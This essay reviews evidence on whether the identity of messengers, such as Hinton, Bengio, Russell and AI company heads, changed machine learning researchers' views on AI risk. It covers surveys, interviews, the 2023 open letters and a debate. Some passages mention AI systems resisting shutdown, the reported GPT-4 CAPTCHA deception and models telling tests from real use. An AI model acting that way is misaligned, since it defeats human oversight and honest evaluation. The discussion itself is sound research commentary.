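Gates (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, describes a pilot study by Vael Gates, who studies researchers' opinions about AI, and Collin Burns. They picked authors at random from the 2021 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the field's three leading conferences. About 28 of these people read or watched eight short pieces on AI safety. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Several of the pieces were about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Combining the three ratings gave this order:

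| Rank | Author | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, machine learning professor | Styles of thinking about future AI systems |
| 2 | Vael Gates, interviewer of AI researchers | What AI researchers think about the risks |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, language-processing researcher | Why his colleagues should engage with AI safety |
| 4 | John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI | Common arguments about alignment |
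| 5 | Stuart Russell, AI professor | A brief case for concern |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | An overview of research directions |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at Open Philanthropy | How deep learning could produce dangerous goals |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher at Open Philanthropy | Existential risk from AI that seeks power |

Some of these places are close. Gates treats the pieces by Gates and Bowman as tied, and also those by Schulman and Russell. Even Steinhardt's lead is uncertain. His posts scored 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One reader of the results calculated that a gap at least this large would occur 29% of the time if researchers liked the two equally. Cotra and Carlsmith clearly scored lower on agreement. But participants found Cotra's essay about as informative as Russell's, much as Hovland and Weiss's students learned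 facts as well from sources they distrusted as from those they trusted.

The participants' written comments repeated several complaints. They wanted to hear from AI researchers, and disliked philosophical approaches and any focus on existential risk or on fears. They asked for realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation. Gates concluded that the field needs more material written by machine learning researchers for machine learning researchers, and admitted that the three lowest-ranked pieces were popular among effective altruists. (Gates and Burns thought they were great too.)

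Gates had left the authors' names on the texts, so the wish to hear from AI researchers is direct evidence that some participants cared who was speaking. The ranking is much weaker evidence. The three authors who are not AI researchers came second, seventh and eighth, but a random ordering of the eight pieces would place those three at least this low about one time in five. Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and still came sixth, and Russell, probably the best-known scientist on the list, finished behind Gates.

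The texts also differed in how much a reader had to accept to agree with them. Participants read only the introduction and first three posts of Steinhardt's series, which barely mention existential risk, and a researcher could agree with all of it without changing their work. Carlsmith's talk, at the other end of the table, was entirely about existential risk. Researchers may have preferred Steinhardt because he is a machine learning professor, or because he hardly mentioned the subject they disliked.

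Gates's talk counts against both explanations, since it dealt with alignment and catastrophe throughout and came from someone outside the field. Its success could still fit the idea that authors matter. The talk reported what about a hundred AI researchers had said in interviews, so in a sense the audience was hearing from its colleagues. Participants who had not yet been paid may also have been polite because Gates was running the survey, although Gates thought they criticised the other pieces freely enough.

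Everyone went through the material in the same order, beginning with Russell and Bowman. Carlsmith came immediately after Steinhardt, whose piece participants liked best, so he could have been rated lower by comparison, and any annoyance with him could have carried over to Cotra, who came next. Random ordering would have removed this problem. A more basic limitation is that none of the three questions measured whether readers had become more worried, so a well-written article on an unrelated subject, such as compilers, might have scored higher than all eight.

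A reader of the results pointed out that complaints about "speculative" and "philosophical" writing may depend on who wrote it, since people may call a claim deep when a respected colleague makes it and speculative when a stranger does. The reader proposed repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates doubted that there would be time, money or access to researchers for that, but thought the results already supported the view that status matters. The results are compatible with that view, but they would look much the same if researchers preferred cautious, technical writing from anyone.

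### A reading chosen at random

Field avoided the problem of order by randomising which text each person read. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers. Of the 111 who answered, 87 got past the reading to the last part of the survey. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale before and after reading an excerpt that took less than five minutes. They also rated how plausible and convincing the excerpt was.

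Of the four texts excerpted, Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* summarises the alignment problem, Joy's essay from 2000 is mostly about other technologies, and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* tells a vivid story about the near future. The fourth, the *Wired* article on a method for blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it mentions neither human-level AI nor existential risk.

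Participants found Russell the most convincing, but no excerpt changed their beliefs by a statistically significant amount. After reading, they were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say that technical researchers should be concerned. Field suggests that experts' arguments were received better than alarming scenarios or journalism. Russell's text had ranked fifth of eight in Gates and Burns's study, so it may have done better here partly because the competition was weaker. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, so it is hard to treat this as a comparison between an expert and outsiders.

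The lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence that there was none. Splitting 87 people four ways leaves about 22 in each group. Answers to the nine statements had standard deviations of roughly 1.2 points, so a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about one point on the five-point scale. Few people move that far after five minutes' reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after removes some of the noise, but Field could still have missed a modest effect or a modest difference between authors.

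Field also does not state whether the excerpts carried their authors' names. If they did not, his experiment tested only the excerpts' content, except among participants who recognised the texts. The objections he quotes are mostly about reasoning. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization", and another of naive extrapolation from a graph. A third compared the argument to the books of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting a technological singularity. That objection is also partly about reasoning, but it suggests that readers can think less of a warning because it resembles an earlier writer's work, regardless of who wrote the warning.

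Field himself puts more weight on familiarity with AI safety ideas than on authorship. He asked participants how well they knew terms from AI safety research, including "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew that term at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Participants who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well were also less likely to expect future AIs to be mere tools without goals of their own (29% against 41%). Field infers that much scepticism may come from not having encountered the arguments.

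The messenger's main job would then be to get researchers to listen at all. However, the cause could run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. They know the vocabulary from their work, which they presumably chose because they were worried. This small group may account for a good part of the pattern. The relationship is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with calling catastrophic risks overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer.

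### Talking to researchers

Conversation may persuade researchers more than a short text, because a speaker can answer objections. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. All but five came from lists of submissions to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment.

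Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 replied and 51% of those, about 42 people, said yes. That would be 43% of the original 97 even if the interview had no lasting effect on anyone else. Gates also asked whether the interview had led them to take any new action in their work, and 15% said it had.

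These numbers are striking for an hour's conversation with someone outside the field, and they are evidence against the idea that researchers only listen to other researchers. But interviewees weren't asked in which direction their beliefs had changed, and because the interviewer was the one asking, friendly interviewees might not have wanted to disappoint. The answers about new actions also call for caution, because none of the people who reported one had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, which Gates found strange. They may have done more than they expected to, or they may have counted something as small as reading a paper.

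Around the same time, Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, was having similar conversations without a questionnaire. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he estimates that he spoke to between 100 and 200 people, from bachelor's students to senior faculty, in settings from brief chats to invited talks. Most were more open than he had expected. They were less likely to take him seriously if he began with existential risk, and more interested if he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing what happens inside a neural network. Because the speaker was the same each time, this is some evidence that content matters apart from the author, but he kept no systematic record and probably adapted his pitch to the listener.

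Hobbhahn also noticed that academics tended to ignore blog posts but took papers seriously, even papers that had not been peer reviewed. Readers apparently take the format of a paper as a sign that its author belongs to the profession. The format can't be essential, because Steinhardt's blog posts still topped the ranking by Gates and Burns.

The more senior the academics were, the more quickly they tended to dismiss Hobbhahn's concerns. He offers three possible reasons: professors have built their standing on their current research, they have watched earlier waves of excitement about AI collapse, and they were far more experienced than he was. Only the last concerns who gave the warning. He had talked to only a handful of professors, though, and Gates's interviews suggest a different pattern. Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how often other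 scientists cite someone's papers, and researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic. The two findings may not conflict, since Gates's interviewees had a median age of about 30 and included only three full professors.

Over several years Hobbhahn found these conversations getting easier, but he could not tell why. His pitch had improved, and he had become a doctoral student, which may have earned him more trust. He could now refer people to established academics who shared the concern, and AI had advanced enough for listeners to imagine the danger. In his experience, even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed their research. Some mainly wanted to describe their existing work as safety, as Open Philanthropy had feared its grant applicants would.

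Outreach of this kind, if done poorly, could also leave senior researchers less interested in AI safety than before. *Arkose is closing*, written by an organisation that held calls with authors from the same three conferences, mentions this risk only as a guess about why funders had lost interest in the project. No one seems to have measured how often it happens.

### Newer evidence

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), gave a talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Kestin, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the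 subject raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. Among the ten who described their knowledge as expert, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

Two people are too few to show that Soares put experts off. If each was equally likely to move up or down, both would move down one time in four. It is less surprising that no expert moved up, because people learn little from hearing an argument they already know. The audience's prior familiarity was unrelated to its estimates before the talk. Field's survey would suggest otherwise, but these people had chosen to attend an evening about extinction. They were also not mainly machine learning researchers, and there was no second speaker to compare with Soares.

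For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked about AI that could do AI research and so speed up its own development. Twenty of the researchers named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an "intelligence explosion". At the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, that phrase was still followed by "science or fiction?". Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies were.

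The study did not compare responses to different messengers, but it suggests that researchers can adopt an idea they once associated with outsiders. One participant defended the word "singularity" while acknowledging that people mock it. Still, Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and they found seven of the 25 participants by searching for publications on related topics. The sample may underrepresent people who considered the subject ridiculous, since they had little reason to spend an hour taking part. AI was also writing a good deal of code by 2025, so researchers may have been responding more to their own tools than to anyone's warning.

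### The same words under different names

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, ran the kind of experiment on economists that is missing for machine learning researchers. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with 15 statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists. Participants saw each statement with its mainstream source, a less mainstream source or no source. For example, some saw a statement attributed to Friedrich Hayek, while others saw the same statement attributed to Sigmund Freud. The survey also gave each supposed author's discipline, affiliation and a publication to make the difference obvious.

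Replacing the mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by 22% of a standard deviation, and removing the name lowered it by 35%. This suggests that people agree more when there is a less mainstream name than when there is none, but part of the 35% may be due to a note that the group without names had also read. The note explained that the survey withheld sources so that people would judge the content alone, which may have made them more critical.

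When asked afterwards, 82% of the economists said that a claim should be evaluated only by its content, but their own answers had depended on the name attached to a claim. This is a reason not to rely on what machine learning researchers say about their own standards, and it means that Field's participants could have been influenced by a name without mentioning it.

Javdani and Chang regard the effect as bias. It need not be, because under Bayes' theorem a competent author's endorsement is some evidence for a claim the reader can't check. The economists were reacting partly to ideology, however, and disagreements about AI may not follow such familiar lines. The result shows that an author's name can influence how highly trained academics judge a claim, but the effect could be much larger or smaller among machine learning researchers.

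A version for AI risk would give researchers one passage under the name of, say, a leading AI scientist, a philosopher or the head of an AI company, with an unsigned version as the baseline. The number of people needed per name, $n$, depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, $\delta$, and on how much ratings vary between people, measured by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

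The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. Suppose that half a point on a seven-point scale is worth detecting and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is an assumption. Then each name needs about 141 people. The ratings that Gates and Burns collected seem to have varied less, with a standard deviation near 1.1, while an effect as small as the economists' would call for a much larger sample:

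| Difference to detect | People per name | Invitations for two names, if 10% reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half a point, standard deviation 1.5 | 141 | about 2,800 |
| Half a point, standard deviation 1.1 | 76 | about 1,500 |
| 22% of a standard deviation | 324 | about 6,500 |

With three names and an unnamed version, the assumptions in the top row imply about 5,600 invitations. That is feasible, since AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, had 2,778 respondents in 2023. According to its *FAQ*, the group paid people, sent many reminders and obscured the topic in its invitation so that those with strong opinions would not be the only ones to reply. The name-swap experiment would also need to obscure its topic, and its invitation should leave out the names of all the supposed authors, unlike the one for Müller and Bostrom's survey.

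A study would need far fewer participants if each person rated several texts. If everyone read eight passages, four randomly assigned to one name and four to another, about 35 people would be enough to detect a half-point difference, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 and a similar effect of the name on everyone. Gates and Burns had eight texts and about 28 people, so their pilot would have been nearly large enough to answer the question if they had randomly assigned the names. However, the results of such a small study would apply only to those eight passages, and participants might guess its purpose by the third or fourth.

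To separate the effect of the author from that of the content, the experiment would also need two versions of the passage, one that talks about extinction and one that describes the same technical problem without mentioning it. It could then show whether a respected name makes researchers more tolerant of talk of extinction, or whether they dislike it from anyone. Detecting a half-point difference between two effects takes about 1,130 people in total, four times the 282 needed to detect a single half-point effect.

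The passages would also have to be obscure, or readers would recognise them. Javdani and Chang received fewer than a dozen emails from economists who had spotted a wrong attribution, but machine learning is a smaller field where people know each other's views, and few would believe that LeCun had written a warning about extinction. Living scientists might also object to being credited with statements they never made, even if the organisers explained the deception afterwards.

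A study could avoid deceiving anyone by using a text that very different people signed and telling each group about a different signatory. The 2015 open letter is too mild for this, because nearly everyone would agree with it whoever had signed it. The 2023 extinction statement is strong enough to divide researchers, and its signatories include both Hinton and Altman. But most machine learning researchers have probably heard of it by now and have some idea of who signed.

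## What changed when leading researchers and company heads signed in 2023?

Until the spring of 2023, most of the famous people warning about AI worked outside machine learning, with Russell as the main exception. Within ten weeks, by the end of May, they also included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI.

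### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It was much more demanding than the mild letter the institute had organised in 2015, because it asked a handful of companies to interrupt their main business. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, while other AI research could continue. The worries in the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), range from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

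According to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories, including Musk, learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. In June, however, Rudyard Griffiths, executive director of the Canadian news site The Hub, introduced Max Tegmark as the man who had led the call for a moratorium "with Elon Musk".

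The organisers had put scientists first. e-Discovery Team's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023) lists Bengio and Russell first, followed by Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the politician Andrew Yang. IT Business also named Evan Sharp, a co-founder of Pinterest, and Rachel Bronson, president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Decoder reported three signatories from DeepMind but, at that point, none from OpenAI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign.

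By 31 March the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories. These totals are less impressive than they sound, because a chief executive may run a tiny firm and a professor may teach any subject. Pranksters had also added false names after the letter leaked early, though the institute vouched for the names at the top of the list. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures, while *Why They're Worried* gives over 50,000 within two months. Later checking may explain the difference.

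For that study, two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, emailed 143 early signatories. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

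The signatories who replied shared an unease about the speed of development. Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton's co-author on the reinforcement learning textbook, complained that a civil engineer would never build a new kind of bridge and just let the public try it. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Others hoped to get the attention of regulators or the public. About three quarters of the people contacted did not reply, and signatories with reservations may have been more eager than most to explain themselves.

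Researchers could refuse to sign and still be concerned about AI. Murray, writing for the University of California, quotes a researcher who had spent five or six years working out how to interpret language models. The researcher did not sign because the letter lacked "concrete, real dangers and actionable plans". He worried that companies would put the models to critical uses when the models were less reliable than they seemed. Vardi signed, although he was also preoccupied with present dangers.

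### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton did not sign either, nor did he sign a separate letter about AI's risks that 19 current and former leaders of the AAAI released several days later. The San Juan Daily Star reports that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit his job at Google. He announced his departure on 1 May, aged 75. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". He added that Google had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He was therefore not trying to expose misconduct, unlike some people who later resigned from AI companies.

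Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told an interviewer, as quoted in Fortune (2023). He worried about convincing fakes, lost jobs, malicious use and loss of control, and he wanted scientists to stop scaling up AI until they knew whether they could control it.

Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023) described alarm about AI as a popular pastime for people as different as Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger, and said insiders' concerns were "attracting particular attention". DW attributed the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" to Hinton, but it comes from the pause letter, which he had not signed.

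Hinton was 75 and already famous, so he gave up less by resigning than a young employee with unsold shares would have. His change of mind is better evidence than his resignation, because someone with a fixed bias towards alarm would have warned of the danger years earlier and would have had no reason to cast doubt on his own life's work.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio gives a fuller account of how his opinion changed. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He recalls that he understood the argument but kept to his research because human-level AI still seemed decades or even centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected.

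GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which Bengio had believed would require new ideas. The improvement probably came from more computing power and better or more data, not a basic change in design. He had also spent over two years on a method that might soon supply what was still missing. For both reasons, he decided his old estimate was far too long and replaced it with 5 to 20 years, at 90% confidence.

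He also took up Hinton's argument that a computer system that worked on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically exceed it, because computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can. Two people exchange about 39 bits of information a second by talking.

Russell was about as credible a messenger as Bengio could have had, a fellow AI professor who had argued the case in a book, but it took a chatbot to change what Bengio worked on. Bengio already knew the argument when he changed his mind about the timing, though, so Russell may have prepared him to see the chatbot as a warning. This account relies on Bengio's memory of his own reasoning, written some months later, and he says cognitive biases are probably still affecting his thinking.

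Bengio's views changed in stages. When he explained why he had signed the pause letter, he stressed disinformation, concentrated power and commercial competition, and said that he would probably not have signed a year earlier. He also distanced himself from much of the writing on existential risk. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he told readers who asked why he had signed alongside people with opposite politics that a signature on one subject does not commit anyone to the other signatories' opinions. By the end of May he was willing to sign a one-sentence statement about extinction. He then read more of the safety research and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

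Hinton and Bengio did not change their minds independently. They were longtime colleagues reacting to the same few products, and one borrowed an argument from the other. Their reversals are therefore weaker evidence than those of two unconnected scientists would be.

### A sentence that company heads could sign

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released its extinction statement on 30 May. Its 22 words did not mention a policy, a date or how AI might kill anyone. In a preamble, which AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* reproduces, CAIS explained that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts had such concerns. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. The names mattered more than the wording for this purpose, because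 a researcher who worried in private and assumed that colleagues would laugh could now point to Hinton's signature.

Vincent reported for Australia's ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the center had persuaded important people in the industry to go public. It confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute. About 350 people signed at first. According to the podcast Obsolete, Hinton and Bengio were listed first, followed by Altman and the heads of the other leading labs. No leader from Meta, LeCun's employer, signed. Hassabis later said he had thought hard about whether to sign.

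The table counts the most prominent signatories of each document to show how the two groups differed. For the pause letter, it uses the first six names in e-Discovery Team's copy and four more that IT Business or The Decoder singled out. For the extinction statement, it uses the 15 people named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

| Role | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
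| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers and other computer scientists | 3 (Bengio, Russell, Gary Marcus) | 10 (including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Barto) |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 0 | 3 |
| Other company heads and founders | 4 (Musk, Wozniak, Sharp, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI) | 0 |
| Others | 3 (Harari, Yang, Bronson) | 2 (an inventor of internet telephony and a former president of Estonia) |

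The comparison exaggerates the difference, since journalists look for celebrities and the center wanted to advertise its scientists. The top row also omits commercial ties. For example, Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and David Silver worked at DeepMind. But the second row reflects a real difference, because the heads of the leading companies would agree that their work might contribute to human extinction but not ask for a pause in it.

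Struckman and Kupiec interviewed signatories of the pause letter, but nobody seems to have done the same for the extinction statement. The statement is a single sentence, which leaves less room for hidden disagreement, but people with very different estimates of the risk can still endorse it.

### Equally senior opponents

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark argued that it does, against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute. Griffiths interviewed all four beforehand.

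LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem". He argued that nobody can yet say how to make human-level AI safe because nobody has designed it, just as nobody in 1930 could have said how to make a turbojet safe. He expected engineers to begin with systems much less intelligent than people, run them where they could do no harm, and improve them step by step. If engineers could not make a system safe, he thought they would not build it, as earlier engineers had given up on nuclear-powered cars. He also denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He said evolution gave that desire to baboons and chimpanzees, which live in hierarchies, but not to orangutans.

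LeCun's orangutan example does not answer Bengio's argument from instrumental convergence, which is that a system could resist being switched off without any desire to dominate. LeCun's stronger reply is that engineers would see such behaviour in weak systems and correct it. That would work only if the signs appeared early and the companies that saw them were willing to stop. Tegmark doubted that companies would stop, because one that refuses to hand decisions to AI may lose to one that does.

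The two sides also disagreed about language models. LeCun conceded that these would be "intrinsically unsafe" if making them larger were enough to reach human-level intelligence. But he thought they lacked essential components, and bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. So far language models have become more dominant, though the bet runs until 2028. LeCun's confidence about safety depended partly on this forecast, and Hinton's experience of building AI had led him to a different forecast.

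Mitchell mainly disputed the evidence. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots. She found that a person had suggested hiring the worker, typed everything in and guided the model throughout. (The Future of Life Institute had used the same episode to defend the pause letter, though it acknowledged that someone had prompted GPT-4.) Mitchell considered misuse by malicious people the only plausible route to catastrophe, and thought society had enough layers of protection to survive it. Her correction shows that the systems of 2023 were less independent than the headlines implied. It is much weaker evidence about later systems, and Bengio agreed that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself.

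Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against it, which implies about 64% to 36%, and declares LeCun and Mitchell the winners. About nine in ten people had said beforehand that they might change their minds, but few apparently did. The voting system failed at the end, so the audience had to vote by email. Even if nobody had changed their mind, the same swing would have appeared if supporters were about 12% less likely than opponents to vote again, so the result does not show that LeCun and Mitchell persuaded anyone. It does show that Bengio did not win over many doubters when an equally eminent scientist was there to contradict him.

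Bengio wondered how colleagues who shared his values could disagree with him so strongly. He suggested that researchers find it painful to think their work may be destructive, and take comfort in reassuring arguments. This may well be true of some people, but LeCun told Griffiths he had thought about these questions for a long time, and a psychological explanation for an opinion does not show that it is wrong.

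### What replaced the old objection

Some real experts had been worried for years, as Alexander's list showed in 2015, but after May 2023 hardly anyone could claim otherwise. According to the center, Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Unlike Russell, who had mostly worked on other approaches to AI, they had also helped invent deep learning, so critics could not dismiss them as outsiders to the technology.

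Some replies were accordingly more respectful than researchers had usually been toward Musk. In Andrew Ng's newsletter, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* acknowledged that the extinction statement came from scientists whom the writer "really" respected, but it did not agree with them.

The most direct replacement for the old objection was that the experts disagree. Two of the three deep learning laureates were worried and the third was not, so deferring to prizewinners gave no clear answer. A subtler objection was that building AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects. Mitchell suggested that some AI scientists want to believe their work will change the world, and come to trust their own speculations too much. This objection applies to LeCun's reassurances as much as to Hinton's fears, and sceptics had overlooked it when they dismissed Musk for not being an AI researcher.

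Mitchell called it "great marketing" for company heads to say that their product could destroy humanity, while Tegmark found their signatures extremely encouraging. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists other criticisms of the signatories, including that they wanted to keep out competitors, that they ignored present harms, and that some of them had the power to pause AI development themselves. The last criticism fits Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, but they signed only the extinction statement, not the letter that asked companies to pause. *Measuring the Machine* calls both texts "the Pause letters", and readers who treat them as one will blame the people who asked for a pause for what the company heads did.

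### From open letters to a commissioned report

Governments soon consulted the scientists. In July 2023, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). In November, governments at an international summit at Bletchley Park in England backed a report led by Bengio on the state of the science.

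While that was under way, he and 24 co-authors published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in the journal *Science* in May 2024. The co-authors included Hinton, Russell, the prominent Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, but no head of a frontier company. The paper estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This was still a group of like-minded people making demands, but they made them in a journal that academics read, and Hobbhahn had noticed that academics took papers much more seriously than blog posts.

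The official document, now called the International AI Safety Report, came out in an interim version in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full edition, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The report reviews published evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations.

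Contributors to the International AI Safety Report did not have to agree that catastrophe was likely. The 2025 edition reported a consensus that existing systems could not escape human control, but disagreement about the next several years, with some considering loss of control implausible and others likely. An open letter leaves out people who think the danger implausible, because they don't sign it. The 2026 edition added that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. Someone sceptical about extinction can accept this finding and check the research behind it.

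The difference also affects how much each document is worth as evidence. Some experts will worry about AI whether or not the danger is real, and an organiser can always collect their names, so the existence of a letter is weak evidence of danger. The useful evidence is who signed and whether they had changed their minds. A commissioned report is published whatever its authors conclude, so readers can learn from the conclusions themselves.

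The report has weaknesses too. It must satisfy a hundred experts and an advisory panel of government nominees, so it may be blander than many of them would like. It also takes months to write, and the technology can change within weeks. Bengio signed both texts of 2023, so a reader who distrusts him may suspect that the report favours his views. Nobody seems to have tested whether machine learning researchers trust it more than they trusted the letters. The letters continued, and in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had previously asked for a pause, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence.

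Bengio's explanation of his change of mind suggests why he would both sign the pause letter and work on the report. He recalls that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought it conservative to play down a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Scientists, Bengio writes, should avoid claims they can't support, but decision-makers have to act before the evidence is complete. The letter's signatories recommended precautions, as Szilard did, while the report's contributors set out the evidence and left governments to decide on precautions.

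## Did researchers' views move as the messengers changed?

The several hundred people who signed the extinction statement were a small part of the field. AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers mostly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so its surveys can help show whether the signatories' colleagues came to agree with them. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom had given their warnings by 2016. The 2022 survey took place a few months before ChatGPT came out, and the 2023 survey about five months after the extinction statement. If Hinton, Bengio and the company heads changed many minds, the answers should differ mainly between 2022 and 2023.

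### Support for safety research

Each survey asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to its priority at the time. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers a similar question in 2019, as reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The last column shows how many wanted AI safety research to have more priority.

| Survey | People contacted | Replies | Response rate | Wanted more priority |
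| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | At least 259 | Somewhat above 15% | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues, September–October 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| AI Impacts, mid-2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | About 17% | Slightly below 70% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

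Zhang and colleagues cautioned that the jump between 2016 and 2019 might come from a change of definition. In 2016 AI Impacts defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities, and its examples included research on long-term existential risks. Zhang and colleagues defined it as work on making AI "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what its operator intends, and left existential risk out of their examples. A researcher who dismissed the risk of extinction could have answered "about the same" in 2016 and "more" in 2019 without changing their mind.

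The later surveys largely remove this problem. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), AI Impacts kept the old definition, which included existential risk, and still found support of about 70%. The rise of more than 20 points since 2016 is therefore based on the same definition. It is also too large to be explained by sampling error, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points even if only 100 people had answered the question in 2016. Because of the change of definition, it is uncertain whether most of the rise had happened by 2019, but nearly all of it came before ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement.

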